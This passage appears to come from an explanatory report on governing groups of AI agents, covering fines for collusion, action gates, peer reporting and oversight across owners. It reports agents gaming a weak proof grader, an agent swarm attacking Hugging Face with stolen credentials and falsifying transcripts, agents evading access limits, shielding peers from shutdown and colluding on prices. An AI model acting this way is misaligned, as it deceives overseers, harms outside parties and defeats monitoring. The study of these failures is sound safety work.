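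In some runs, up to 10% of the agents turned adversarial at step 200 of 2,000. Detection took a median of 71 steps, and more than 177 in a quarter of cases. When 10% of the agents were adversarial, the agent that the program ranked as most responsible was an adversary 97% of the time. The loop helped less in large groups. With 500 agents, it reduced violations by 4.1% when 5% of the agents were adversarial and by 1.5% when none were. It could also increase inequality. In the resource game with 50 agents, the Gini index of the shares rose from 0.141 to 0.156, although the earlier version of the paper reported that the method reduced inequality.

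The agents in these games don't resemble language-model agents much. They are programs that learn from numerical rewards, and their only action is to choose a quantity. A language-model agent in use usually isn't learning from rewards, so taking some away would have little effect unless somebody told the agent. A bank that rents its models also couldn't insert a patch into them, although it could filter the actions they try to take.

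### Fines for dividing a market

Penalties appear more promising in an experiment with language models. The experiment tests a proposal in *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) to govern agents as institutions govern people, through published rules with consequences. The paper distinguishes a norm, such as "firms must not collude", from a rule, which also states the consequence of a violation. An instruction in a prompt is usually only a norm.

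Their rules are set out in a *governance graph*, a public map of the standings an agent can have and the ways it can move between them. In one version, the standings are active, warned, fined and suspended, and agents that improve can return to active. A monitoring program called the Oracle checks public records for signs of a violation, and a second program, the Controller, imposes the consequence set by the published rules. The agents don't need good values for this to work, as long as breaking the rules isn't profitable on average. If collusion earns a firm an extra $100 per round and the chance of a sanction in that round is 25%, the sanction has to cost at least $400.

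Choosing the number of standings involves a compromise. The simplest graph has only two, active and suspended, so a small pricing anomaly could bring the same punishment as systematic manipulation. Finer responses need more standings, as the law of requisite variety would suggest, but Pierucci and colleagues warn that large graphs are harder to understand and calibrate.

In a companion paper with the same main title, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested a governance graph on simulated markets. Two firms, each run by a language model, repeatedly chose how much of two products to make, and the price of each product fell as total output rose. The firms couldn't send each other messages, but they could collude by dividing the market, with each making one product and leaving the other to its rival.

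The researchers measured how far each firm specialised and how far one firm dominated each product. The second measure is the sum of the firms' squared market shares. An even split gives 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, a split of 90 to 10 gives 0.82, and a monopoly gives 1. They compared both measures with the values expected if each firm made its best reply to the other's output, and graded the excess from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe).

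They ran 90 simulations under each of three regimes. In the first, the firms had no rules. In the second, their prompts banned collusion. In the third, the firms were subject to the governance graph and received a notice each round about their standing, the penalties and how to recover.

| Measure | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
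| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Firms' combined profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The governance graph reduced collusion in all six combinations of models, which included GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The written ban did not reliably reduce collusion. When both firms ran GPT-5 Mini, the mean collusion grade was higher with the ban (3.60) than without it (2.93).

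The published threat of a fine was not enough to make most firms comply. The Controller acted in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 427 fines. Fines started at 35% of a round's profit and could rise to all of it. The market therefore seems to have improved through repeated correction, starting around the fifth round, when the first sanction took effect.

It is less clear which part of the correction worked. Firms under the governance graph received both fines and regular notices, while firms under the written ban received neither. No regime in the main comparison gave firms notices without fines, so some of the improvement may have come from telling the models, round after round, that their conduct looked like collusion. That would help operators, because notices require fewer resources than fines and are easier to introduce.

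The measures that triggered the sanctions also determined the final grades, so the result is open to Goodhart's law. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms could learn to stay just below the thresholds. The prices customers paid would have been a useful independent check. The fall in profits is not an independent check, because the fines were deducted from profits.

In a market with two firms, suspending one stops its production and gives its rival a monopoly until it returns. The correction then produces the concentration it was supposed to prevent. This happened 12 times. The Controller turned down another 244 requests for suspension because the signs of coordination had not lasted long enough.

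The loop uses component-level and interaction signals together. The Oracle can calculate a firm's specialisation from that firm's output alone, but needs both firms' outputs to tell which one dominates a product or whether they changed their output at the same time. Neither signal proves collusion, since a firm may specialise because it can make one product more cheaply. Of the loops discussed here, this one has the most direct evidence for groups of language models, but that evidence covers only two firms at a time, and both firms' outputs were public. In a larger market, a group of sellers could divide up the customers in ways these measures would miss.

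### A regulator that learns from its agents

The operators of both systems choose the standard in advance. In their lecture slides *Self-Governing Multi-Agent Systems*, Pitt and Mertzani (2024) describe a regulator that instead learns what to do from the agents it regulates. They build on Mick Ashby's requirement of influence, but argue that in a changing group of agents, the regulator and the agents have to influence each other.

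Each agent forms an opinion about the regulator's policy by listening to one of four "voices": its own experience, the experts it trusts, its neighbours in a social network, or the wider community. After the regulator changes its policy, the agent gives more weight to the voice it followed if the change is welcome, and less if it is unwelcome. With a 10% adjustment, a weight of 1 rises to 1.1 or falls to 0.9.

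The regulator receives the agents' combined opinion and chooses a policy that it expects to satisfy them. It learns by trial and error, using a standard method called Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q of how good each policy is in each situation:

Q(new) = Q(old) + a × [r + γ × (best Q in the next situation) − Q(old)].

Here r is the satisfaction the policy has just produced, γ is the importance of the future and a is the speed of learning. Suppose a policy's old estimate is 2 and it produces a satisfaction of 3. If the best estimate for the next situation is 4, a is 0.5 and γ is 0.9, the new estimate is 2 + 0.5 × (3 + 3.6 − 2) = 4.3. The higher estimate makes the regulator more likely to choose that policy again.

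In *Requisite Social Influence in Self-Regulated Systems*, Mertzani and Pitt (2024) used simulations to find out when such a system stays stable. According to the lecture, it was stable when the regulator learned and the agents aimed to follow the experts or the community. The regulator influenced the agents when it learned, but not when it chose policies at random. The agents influenced the regulator only if they had one of those two aims. When each agent pursued its own short-term satisfaction instead, the group split between different voices, and its combined opinion probably gave the regulator little guidance.

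Pitt and Mertzani conclude that this design points the way towards ethical regulators. But neither stability nor the agents' satisfaction shows that a group is behaving ethically. Two sellers that fix prices may both be very satisfied, and the customers who pay those prices have no input into the loop. The simulated experts also all agree with one another, which makes it easy to treat their opinion as the truth, whereas real experts on fair lending often disagree.

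This loop uses component-level signals. Each agent reports an opinion and the system combines them, so a middling average could hide a sharply divided group. The agents are simple programs that adjust a few weights. Language models might behave differently, for example by exaggerating their dissatisfaction to push the regulator towards a policy they prefer. Relying on the community's opinions is also risky if agents conform as strongly as those in the experiments by De Marzo and colleagues, because the regulator might then learn from an opinion that holds a majority only because it started with one.

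### A gate in front of each action

*The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) describes an engineering framework that checks each action before it takes effect, whereas fines and penalties come afterwards. An agent called the Proposer suggests an action or a plan. A separate model, the Safety Oracle, returns a safety score and a measure of its own uncertainty. A governance layer adds a second measure of uncertainty, which is high when auditors have examined few similar cases. If either uncertainty reaches its threshold, an enforcement program stops the action and sends it for checking. Otherwise, the program allows actions with a safe score and blocks the rest.

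Their main example is a hospital assistant that drafts messages to patients. A patient reports a possible side effect and asks whether to keep taking a medicine. The assistant drafts a reply, which goes to a reviewer instead of the patient because auditors have checked little advice of this kind under the hospital's current policy. The Oracle's own score isn't enough to decide where the reply goes, because a model can be confident and still be wrong about cases that nobody has tested.

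A second, slower loop corrects the gate. One team searches for harmful actions that the Oracle would allow, and another monitors the running system. Other teams verify the failures against the organisation's norms, decide which are most urgent and write a patch. People, AI agents or a mixture can fill these roles. The patch usually changes the Oracle or the audit records rather than the Proposer, because a small correction is quicker to test and easier to reverse than a retrained model. Operators introduce patches gradually and can roll them back if they cause new problems. A digital signature prevents outsiders from installing a false patch, and a further check prevents anyone from reinstalling an old version with known flaws.

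The gate can stop a familiar kind of harm immediately, but a new kind has to wait for the slower loop. Suppose the agents propose 10,000 actions a day and the gate stops 2% of them as uncertain, which gives reviewers 200 cases a day. If they can handle only 150, the backlog grows by 50 a day, and after a month a new case waits ten days. The hospital could shorten the queue by having the gate stop fewer uncertain actions, but then more untested actions would reach patients.

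Malomgré and Simoens present two demonstrations meant to show that the software runs. In one, they patch an Oracle that judges movement through space. The other is based on a simplified version of the hospital assistant. They say they can't yet offer empirical evidence for all the uses they have in mind, so nobody knows how much harm such a gate would prevent in practice.

The gate would suit language-model agents well, because it doesn't need access to their internal workings. The framework involves many agents, but they are mainly the overseers, and the gate evaluates one proposal at a time, mostly using component-level signals. It would therefore not detect the gap between the two fair lenders' applicants unless the information it received with each proposal also covered both lenders' decisions and the routing. The framework allows for such information, but somebody would have to collect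 it and write a norm that uses it.

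## Agents that report and restrain one another

Agents can monitor one another, in addition to any programs the operator builds to monitor them. If one of the bank's lending agents notices another approving loans on forged documents, it can tell the bank, warn the other agents or refuse to work with that agent. Such a report is an interaction signal, because it depends on what one agent saw another do. If the bank has 1,000 agents, any of them could report misconduct, and many are closer to the work than any auditor. But a report can correct the group only if somebody reads it in time and has the power to act on it.

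### A hundred provers and a weak grader

In September 2026, Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind published *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 472*, they gave 71 mathematical problems, ranging from simple exercises to unproved conjectures, to 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents could post on a public board, send private messages and read a shared library, to which the system added every proof the grader accepted. The researchers instructed the agents not to cheat and told them that any attempt would earn no credit.

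The grader was weaker than this threat implied. According to the technology site tbreak, it looked for forbidden commands and checked that the problem text was unchanged and that the file ran without errors. It did not check whether the proof still proved the original statement.

In the first run the researchers describe, the agents honestly solved 37 problems in 57 minutes. Then an agent called prover-theta found a way to change what a problem meant without changing its text, which made a hard conjecture trivially true. The grader accepted the result, and it appeared in the library. Other agents, browsing the library for useful techniques, copied the trick. Within 27 minutes the system had credited agents with solving all 34 remaining problems.

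| Group | Agents | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9 | Ignored the ban and used the trick |
| Converts | 5 | Hesitated or refused, then cheated |
| Whistleblowers | 24 | Refused to cheat and protested |
| Unaware | 62 | Kept working and never noticed |

All 34 late proofs were fake, according to tbreak. One agent made the same claim in a protest it posted at the time, and the claim is plausible because some of the problems were open conjectures. If it is true, 14% of the agents produced 48% of the credited results. A monitor that counted cheating agents would therefore make the group look much better than one that counted false results. The median agent did nothing wrong. If the five converts had stayed honest, even the 90th percentile of misconduct would have been zero, although the nine exploiters might still have claimed every problem.

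The headcount is also a poor guide to the agents' honesty. By that count, 86% were honest, but 62 of those 86 agents did not know about the trick. Of the 38 that did, 24 (63%) refused to use it.

All 100 agents had the same model and core instructions, though each had a different mathematical persona. An agent's choice of group seems to have depended partly on what it saw. One agent that turned to cheating, prover-mu, at first feared losing credit, but after seeing fake proofs enter the library it wrote that the threat "now appears to be a bluff". Another, prover-nu, tried to beat the cheats by honest work but gave up after losing problems to them. The system awarded each problem permanently to whoever submitted first, so an honest agent could spend a long time on a proof and get nothing. Either agent might well have behaved honestly if tested alone, with no cheats to compete against.

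### Complaints that nobody read

The whistleblowers had no instructions to police the others. Prover-beta audited the library, warned three colleagues in private messages, filed complaints demanding disqualifications, and stopped proving theorems until the organisers restored integrity. Prover-rho reproduced the flaw in a private test but did not submit a fake proof. It posted a public warning, filed a bug report and quit. Others asked the organisers to cancel the cheating agents' credit and reopen the problems.

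The agents sent their complaints to a feedback channel that they believed reached the organisers. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that nobody monitored the channel during the run and that the researchers read the complaints only afterwards. The agents could not dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise whoever had submitted it. Their reports of cheating therefore could not lead to any correction during the run.

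Having a person check the complaints occasionally might not have helped much. Hourly checks would have had only a 45% chance of falling within the 27 minutes of cheating, and some of the fake proofs would already have been submitted by then. A program could have reacted faster, for example by withholding credit for any proof that several agents disputed.

Complaints that go unread during a run can still help researchers identify false results and repair the grader afterwards. Several agents suggested fixes, such as checking that a proof matched the original statement. Two of them, prover-zeta and prover-iota, had also cheated. An operator who ignored their reports would lose useful information, but it would be a mistake to treat the reports as a sign of good character.

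Agents can warn their colleagues without relying on the organisers, but these warnings can backfire. Prover-rho's public post named the kind of trick involved, which could help other agents use it as well as recognise it. The researchers found that the trick spread first through the library and later through messages between agents. Reporting privately to the operator avoids this risk, but it only helps if the operator reads the reports.

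Some of the protest may also have been a response to a suspected test. Prover-phi guessed that someone had planted the open problems to see whether agents would exploit the grader, although the researchers had set out to study collaboration, not cheating.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Two months earlier, a much larger group of agents had behaved very differently while OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym. Each agent in the test has to break into a program using one specified flaw. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way, which they had not intended. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but some with impossible tasks discovered they could leave notes in a shared store of software packages.

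*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what followed. Wijk and Cotra, of the non-profit research organisation METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI with access to about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Most of these were trying to find out how ExploitGym scored their work so that they could deceive the scorer.

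The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

Wijk and colleagues found one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but went on using stolen credentials. A third sought the board's consent to email a dataset's owner and ask for access. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get access), and the third agent complied. There may be other cases that the investigators did not come across. Up to about 50 of the 533 agents did not join the attack, and some of them may have had scruples.

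No agent is known to have alerted a person. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered it. Some thought it was not their job, and others saw no way to do it, though none looked for one. Some agents reported problems to the message board instead. One found a private key in some logs and called for urgent containment there, so its report went to the agents that were probably causing the problem.

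Agents on the board were quite good at restraining one another when their work conflicted. They claimed ownership of shared files, told others to hold off, and vetoed plans. When a file went missing and its owner didn't respond, another agent announced a countdown and waited for objections before replacing it. These checks sometimes failed, as when an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and then went ahead. The agents mostly used the rules to protect the project, and rarely to protect anyone outside it.

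Peer pressure had a similar effect. For agents on the board to learn about the scorer, some had to try experiments that might ruin their own chance of finishing their task. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One agent wrote, "We should obey collective," tried to delay, and then seems to have run the experiment.

The agents also believed that a model would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. OpenAI had no such check, and the agents could have earned full marks with answers they had already worked out illegitimately. Because they believed in the check, many looked for ways to tamper with their transcripts, and about 7% managed to falsify some entries, in what appear to have been small tests. The threat of detection also failed to keep some of DeepMind's provers honest, but they cheated because they had stopped believing in a penalty.

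### Safeguards off, alerts ignored

OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what its models could do without them. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards, system prompts and automatic review that its products use. The company maintains that its production guardrails would have classified the activity as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues did not test this claim, but they think the classifiers for dangerous cyber activity would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

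Other monitoring was on, and it worked better than the response to it. OpenAI's report gives the sequence of events:

| Date (2026) | What people at OpenAI saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May, approximately | A team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | The significance did not reach those in charge of incident response |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to an ExploitGym run and its message board | On-call staff advised that they need not stop the run |
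| 5 July | A second alert, after the agents' activity had brought down the package store | They took the store offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | Suspicious activity inside OpenAI's systems | They investigated and linked it to Hugging Face the next day |

The last alert came six days after the attack ended and three days after Hugging Face disclosed it publicly. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Unlike the provers' complaints, the alert of 27 June reached people who could have stopped the run, although a network scan may look like ordinary work during a test of hacking ability. An operator therefore needs to decide in advance which signals require a halt and who will read them.

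Rao describes two camps of commentators, one that sees the incident as an early machine civilisation and another that sees it as an ordinary security failure with exposed credentials and excessive privileges. Both views could be partly right. Better isolation might have prevented the attack regardless of the agents' attitudes, but poor isolation does not explain why so few of them objected.

### Why one group protested and the other did not

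Of the 38 DeepMind provers that knew about the cheating, 24 protested, whereas the investigators found only a handful of objections among the 1,200 agents on OpenAI's board. This difference has at least four possible explanations.

First, DeepMind gave its agents a place to complain. One of OpenAI's agents considered notifying somebody about the breach but noted that it had no user to tell. A visible reporting channel would be easy to add, and it might have prompted the few agents that thought about alerting people to do so. It is unclear whether it would have led the hundreds that never considered it to report the breach.

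The agents' interests also differed. Each fake proof took a problem away from the honest provers, so the whistleblowers were partly defending their own chances of success. Prover-beta complained that it and its colleagues had been "swindled". OpenAI's agents, by contrast, expected to benefit together from a successful cheat, and the victim was another company. If this difference matters, agents may be more willing to report harm to themselves than harm to customers, which the bank would most want to hear about.

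Selection could also explain some of the gap. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and those that found the message board were usually looking for a way to cheat. The DeepMind figures cover every agent in the run, including those that would never have looked for one.

The models also differed. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran an internal research model that OpenAI calls highly persistent. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the model's training had also taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases.

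The two incidents differ in all four respects, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered. An experimenter could separate two of the explanations by changing the provers' incentives so that a fake proof earned credit for the whole group and harmed only an outsider, then counting how many agents still complained.

### Rules that the agents make themselves

Paglieri and colleagues call the whistleblowers' defeat "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity". In their view, enough agents were willing to uphold the rules, but they lacked the means. They draw on the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation systems. They treat the library of proofs as such a resource, which fake proofs can degrade as overfishing depletes a fishery.

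They recommend open channels that people and agents can both audit, sanctions that increase with repeated offences, a way to resolve disputes, and a say for the agents in making the rules. For the provers, a first fake proof might lose its author the credit and reopen the problem. A second might subject all of that agent's work to a stricter check, and a third might get the agent suspended. These steps resemble the governance graph that reduced collusion between pairs of firms, but the operators wrote the rules for that graph. Even the mildest step might have influenced the converts, because it would have shown that the threat was real and given honest agents another chance at the problem.

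The case for open channels is that the library that spread the trick also exposed it, since Prover-beta could audit the fake proofs only because it could read them. Agents that have no permitted channel may also create a hidden one, whereas an operator can at least read a channel it provides. Besides the Hugging Face incident, Clark reports that in June agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's left about 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki, although they were supposed to have read-only access to the internet. They used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions.

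An operator can restrict a shared library without removing it. DeepMind's library published each proof as soon as a weak grader accepted it. A short delay, during which other agents could challenge the proof, would have preserved the audit and slowed the copying.

The researchers argue that a better grader is not enough, because agents can find new flaws faster than people can repair them. This argument is weakest in mathematics, where a program can rigorously check a formal proof, and a check like the one the whistleblowers proposed should have stopped this trick. The argument is stronger for a bank, since no program can verify that the bank treated a customer fairly in a letter.

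Letting agents make the rules is the riskiest of the proposals. A vote among the 38 provers that knew about the trick might have gone 24 to 14 against it. But on OpenAI's board, more than 90% of the established members joined the attack, so a vote would probably have approved it. Those members had already developed some of the institutions that Paglieri and colleagues recommend, including vetoes and ways of settling who controlled a shared file. Communities that govern a fishery have good reason to protect the fish they depend on, but less reason to protect people downstream. The bank could let its agents write rules about sharing files and disputing one another's work, but not the rules that protect customers.

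### Collusion and false accusations

Agents that are supposed to report one another may instead cover for one another. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2025) considers the risk that AI agents will collude to cause harm, as groups of people do in election fraud and financial scams. Even agents that aren't colluding may report one another less often if the consequences are serious, since models in the peer-preservation experiments sometimes protected their peers from being shut down. Reviewers in small coding teams approved poor work out of deference.

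An agent that reads the evidence afterwards may be too lenient as well. Wijk and colleagues had too many transcripts to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that one of the investigators half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation". In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and the model's summary did not make the deception clear. When the investigators asked a second copy to review the case, it suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, partly on the grounds that the other agents on the board had approved the submission. The investigators saw no specific case of the model lying to them, but they are not confident they would have noticed.

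Agents may also accuse the innocent. Neither incident provides a measured rate of false accusations, but there are reasons to expect some. In Anthropic's translation experiment, agents that were merely getting in one another's way quickly suspected sabotage. On OpenAI's message board, anyone could post under any name, and one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and triggered an action. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, which can show who made an accusation but not whether it is true. By the end of 13 July, at least 19 agents had published keys for checking signatures, and the board contained 429 signed messages.

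The bank could wait for several agents to complain before it acts. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 1% chance of making a false complaint in any hour. If one complaint is enough to halt lending, the bank will halt it needlessly in 63% of hours. If the bank requires three complaints, the figure falls to about 8%, and if it requires five, to 0.3%. DeepMind's 24 whistleblowers could have met any of these thresholds, provided enough of them complained early.

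These figures hold only if the agents' mistakes are independent. If copies of one model all misread the same event, five complaints provide little more evidence than one. Colluding agents can also learn from the threshold how many of them it takes to stop a rival. The bank could limit the damage by making the first response mild and reversible, such as holding the disputed loan for an hour while a person reviews it, instead of suspending the accused agent.

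DeepMind's study can't show how well any of these measures would work, because it had no comparison group in which somebody read the complaints, the agents could challenge a proof, or a fake proof carried a penalty. The same division into cheats, converts and whistleblowers did appear in independent runs, so it was not a fluke. The study's evidence that agents will sometimes report misconduct unprompted is much better than its evidence that stronger institutions would have stopped the cheating. The researchers could test part of the claim about institutions by repeating the run with a person reading the complaints and reopening the disputed problems.

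## Oversight when agents have different owners

Google DeepMind ran all 100 of its provers and OpenAI ran all 1,200 agents on the message board, so each company could have read every log and stopped every agent in its own system. Nobody can do this when agents have different owners, because each owner keeps its own logs, applies its own standards and can switch off only its own agents. Most groups of agents still work for a single owner, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, but agents with different owners are beginning to meet on shared infrastructure.

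### Four shops and one price

Suppose four rival shops sell the same kettle on an online marketplace, and each has an agent that sets its price. The kettle costs each shop £20 and normally sells for £22. Over a month, all four prices climb to £30 and stay there. The agents never exchange messages, but each may have learned that its rivals match price cuts and follow price rises, as agents did in the pricing experiments described earlier.

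Customers would see the same prices if the wholesale cost had risen to £28 and every shop still added £2. An investigator needs the shops' costs or their agents' reasoning to tell the two cases apart, and both are private.

| | Can see | Usually can't see | Can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each shop | Its own costs, and its agent's instructions and reasoning; rivals' public prices | Rivals' costs, instructions and reasoning | Change its agent's instructions, cap its prices or switch it off |
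| The marketplace | Every price and sale, and the time of every change | Costs and reasoning, unless its terms make shops share them | Slow, suspend or expel sellers; change its terms |
| A regulator | Public prices, and any records it has the power to demand | Records that the shops never kept | Investigate and, where the law allows, impose penalties |

Those best placed to notice the problem may have little reason to report it. A shop that finds signs of collusion in its agent's reasoning has evidence against itself and is profiting from the high price. The marketplace may benefit too. If raising the price from £22 to £30 cuts sales from 1,000 kettles to 800, a marketplace that takes a 10% commission earns £2,400 instead of £2,200. The regulator doesn't profit from high prices, but it sees the least and is probably the last to get involved.

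*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department, works through a similar case. In its solution, the marketplace's terms require sellers to monitor their agents' reasoning, report any collusive reasoning and withdraw the agents involved. If that fails, the marketplace looks for matching price rises and automatically suspends the sellers behind them.

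The first measure depends on owners reporting themselves. The second could punish honest shops, because a rise in wholesale costs also produces matching price rises. It would be safer to treat matching prices as a reason to ask for the shops' costs. The concern is still realistic. Reid and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations, where margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors after those competitors adopted pricing algorithms. Those algorithms were not language models and had no explicit way to communicate.

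### Three tiers of governance

Reid and colleagues sort groups of agents into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. An organisation in a later tier needs the controls from the earlier tiers as well as its own.

| Tier | Example | Some of the controls | Open problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular: one organisation governs every agent | A company's coding agents | Fixed formats for messages between agents; a log of the whole chain of actions; permission checks at each step; shutdowns that reach sub-agents | Testing whole groups realistically; approving agents whose possible actions nobody can list; keeping reasoning readable; sharing data on failures |
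| Federated: several organisations accept common rules | Rival sellers on a marketplace | Agreed definitions; joint tests; shared identities and logs; cooling-off periods; market-wide monitoring | Incompatible standards from different vendors; test environments that independent organisations can enter together |
| Open: no common authority | Agents that meet on the internet | Narrow permissions; distrust of every unknown agent; limits on spending and actions; voluntary identity standards | Issuing and cancelling identities; reputations that resist fake accounts; halts across platforms; spotting groups that gain too much capability; keeping messages readable |

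An incident in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents share a chat and a file system, shows the advantage of having one operator. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, and a Claude agent that was asked to look it up created an empty file with a matching name. Four agents then spent four days searching for the list, although people kept telling them it didn't exist. The operator eventually banned o3 for repeatedly spreading false information, but nobody could have banned it from the whole internet.

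In the federated tier, agents can follow the same format and still misunderstand each other. Suppose a buyer's agent orders coffee with the quantity "18" and the delivery date "03-07-2026". The buyer's agent means 18 bags by 7 March, but the supplier's agent reads 18 crates by 3 July. Both readings fit the format, so a program that checks only the format will find no fault. The organisations also have to agree on what each field means. This is fairly easy for a unit of quantity, but much harder for a field that records whether a lender treated an applicant fairly.

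Mistakes are also harder to undo. In another of the study's examples, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit during the negotiations. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The company can't cancel the deal on its own and has to use the marketplace's dispute process. Checking again just before the agreement would have prevented the deal, and a cooling-off period would have given the company time to correct the mistake.

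An organisation in the open tier can restrict its agent so tightly that the agent can do little harm, or join voluntary schemes that help agents verify one another. An organisation may enter this tier without noticing. For example, if a company builds a chat agent for human customers and a customer sends their own agent to ask for a refund, the company is dealing with an agent it doesn't govern.

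The study is a framework based on published research and conversations with industry, and it doesn't measure how much harm its controls prevent. Some of the failures it describes in the open tier, such as agents taking over the registries that other agents depend on, are theoretical. The tiers are most useful for working out who can act. For example, a kettle shop can test its own agent, but only the marketplace can compare all four agents.

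### Identities and shared records

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes markets designed to make agents with different owners easier to oversee. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, are concerned that a network of specialised agents could match the full range of human abilities before any single agent does. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) classifies agent economies by whether they were designed and by how freely they exchange with the outside world. It warns that the present course leads to a vast, unplanned economy with few barriers around it.

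The proposed market would give every agent an identifier that nobody can forge and link it to a verified legal owner. No agent could enter without one, including agents created by other agents. The identifiers would show which agents belong to the same owner, which prices and messages don't reveal. Without the identifiers, the marketplace can't tell whether the four kettle sellers are four firms or one. One owner could also register 50 agents and have them praise one another, which would make a reputation score worthless.

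Fake or duplicate identities are already a practical concern. According to Reid and colleagues, security researchers traced the more than 1.5 million agents on the social network Moltbook to only about 17,000 people, or roughly 88 agents each. One partial solution is Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026 and lets merchants and banks recognise that an agent made a purchase. But no widely trusted body issues identities to agents on the open internet. Cancelling an identity is also difficult there, because nobody can reliably notify everyone who might check it. Identities that expire quickly reduce this problem but are awkward for agents that run for months.

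Shared records would show the sequence of events across owners. If an order passes through agents at three companies, each company's log covers only its own part. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a ledger that participants can add entries to but not remove them from. Each entry contains a short code calculated from the previous entry, so altering an old entry breaks the chain of codes after it. An investigator could use the ledger to trace a harm back through several companies.

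However, the ledger preserves false entries too. Reid and colleagues recommend that each participant sign the record of its own agents' actions, but, as with the signed messages on OpenAI's board, a signature doesn't make an entry true. Investigators can catch some lies by comparing both parties' entries for a deal, but this works less well when both gain from the same lie.

### Entry rules, rate limits and circuit breakers

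Entry rules would provide evidence about an agent before anyone deals with it. In the market that Tomašev and colleagues describe, agents would need certificates showing that they resist attacks, and would pay a deposit before taking on high-stakes tasks. An agent would lose the deposit if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. Safety checks take time and computing power, so careful agents might otherwise lose business to careless ones. The researchers hope that certified agents could charge more, but admit that the costs and risks of complex tasks are hard to estimate in advance. Nobody could learn about the kettle prices from the agents' certificates either, since all four agents could pass every test alone.

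The market could also limit how often agents act, or charge a small fee for each action. Both require it to count actions, and the counts also measure each owner's activity if the market knows who owns each agent. If each agent may make 100 offers an hour, an owner with 50 agents can make 5,000. A limit per owner closes this loophole, but enforcing it requires the same ownership information. Neither limit would have prevented the kettle prices from rising, because a slow climb over a month takes very few price changes.

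A circuit breaker responds to the behaviour of the whole market, which no participant can see from its own records. Suppose 10,000 customers each have an agent that switches to the cheapest energy supplier. One supplier cuts its price by £1 and all 10,000 agents move to it. It can't cope with the demand and raises its price, so they all move to the next supplier, which does the same. Every agent has served its customer sensibly, yet the suppliers swing between having no customers and having far too many. A circuit breaker would count switches across the market, slow the most active agents first, and pause all non-essential activity if that failed. People would then work out the cause before trading resumed.

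Reid and colleagues also suggest a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and its effect on the market, to slow such cycles and give people time to respond. But if suppliers change their prices during the delay, the agents will switch on outdated information and the swings could get worse, as they did in the lending example with late corrections. Staggering the agents' switches might work better. If only a tenth of them could switch in any hour, a supplier would gain 1,000 customers instead of 10,000 before it had to adjust its price. The Cooperative AI Foundation includes this kind of desynchronisation among the measures it would like to fund.

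Researchers also disagree about how much agents should know about how they are policed. Tomašev and colleagues want to hide the exact conditions that trigger an intervention, so that agents can't learn to stay just below the threshold, but the governance graph in *Institutional AI* relies on published rules and penalties. A marketplace could combine the two by publishing its rules and penalties while keeping its statistical thresholds secret. Secret thresholds would make it harder for a seller suspended by mistake to challenge the decision, and for outsiders to check that the marketplace treats all sellers alike.

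Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could capture central controls such as the registry or the circuit breaker and disable them or turn them against others. They also say that many of their measures still need development. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* lists their paper as one of three that inspired a call for research. Google DeepMind (2026), one of the funders, includes stress tests of the protocols for identity, reputation and commitment among the call's topics.

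### Pooling signals without exposing them

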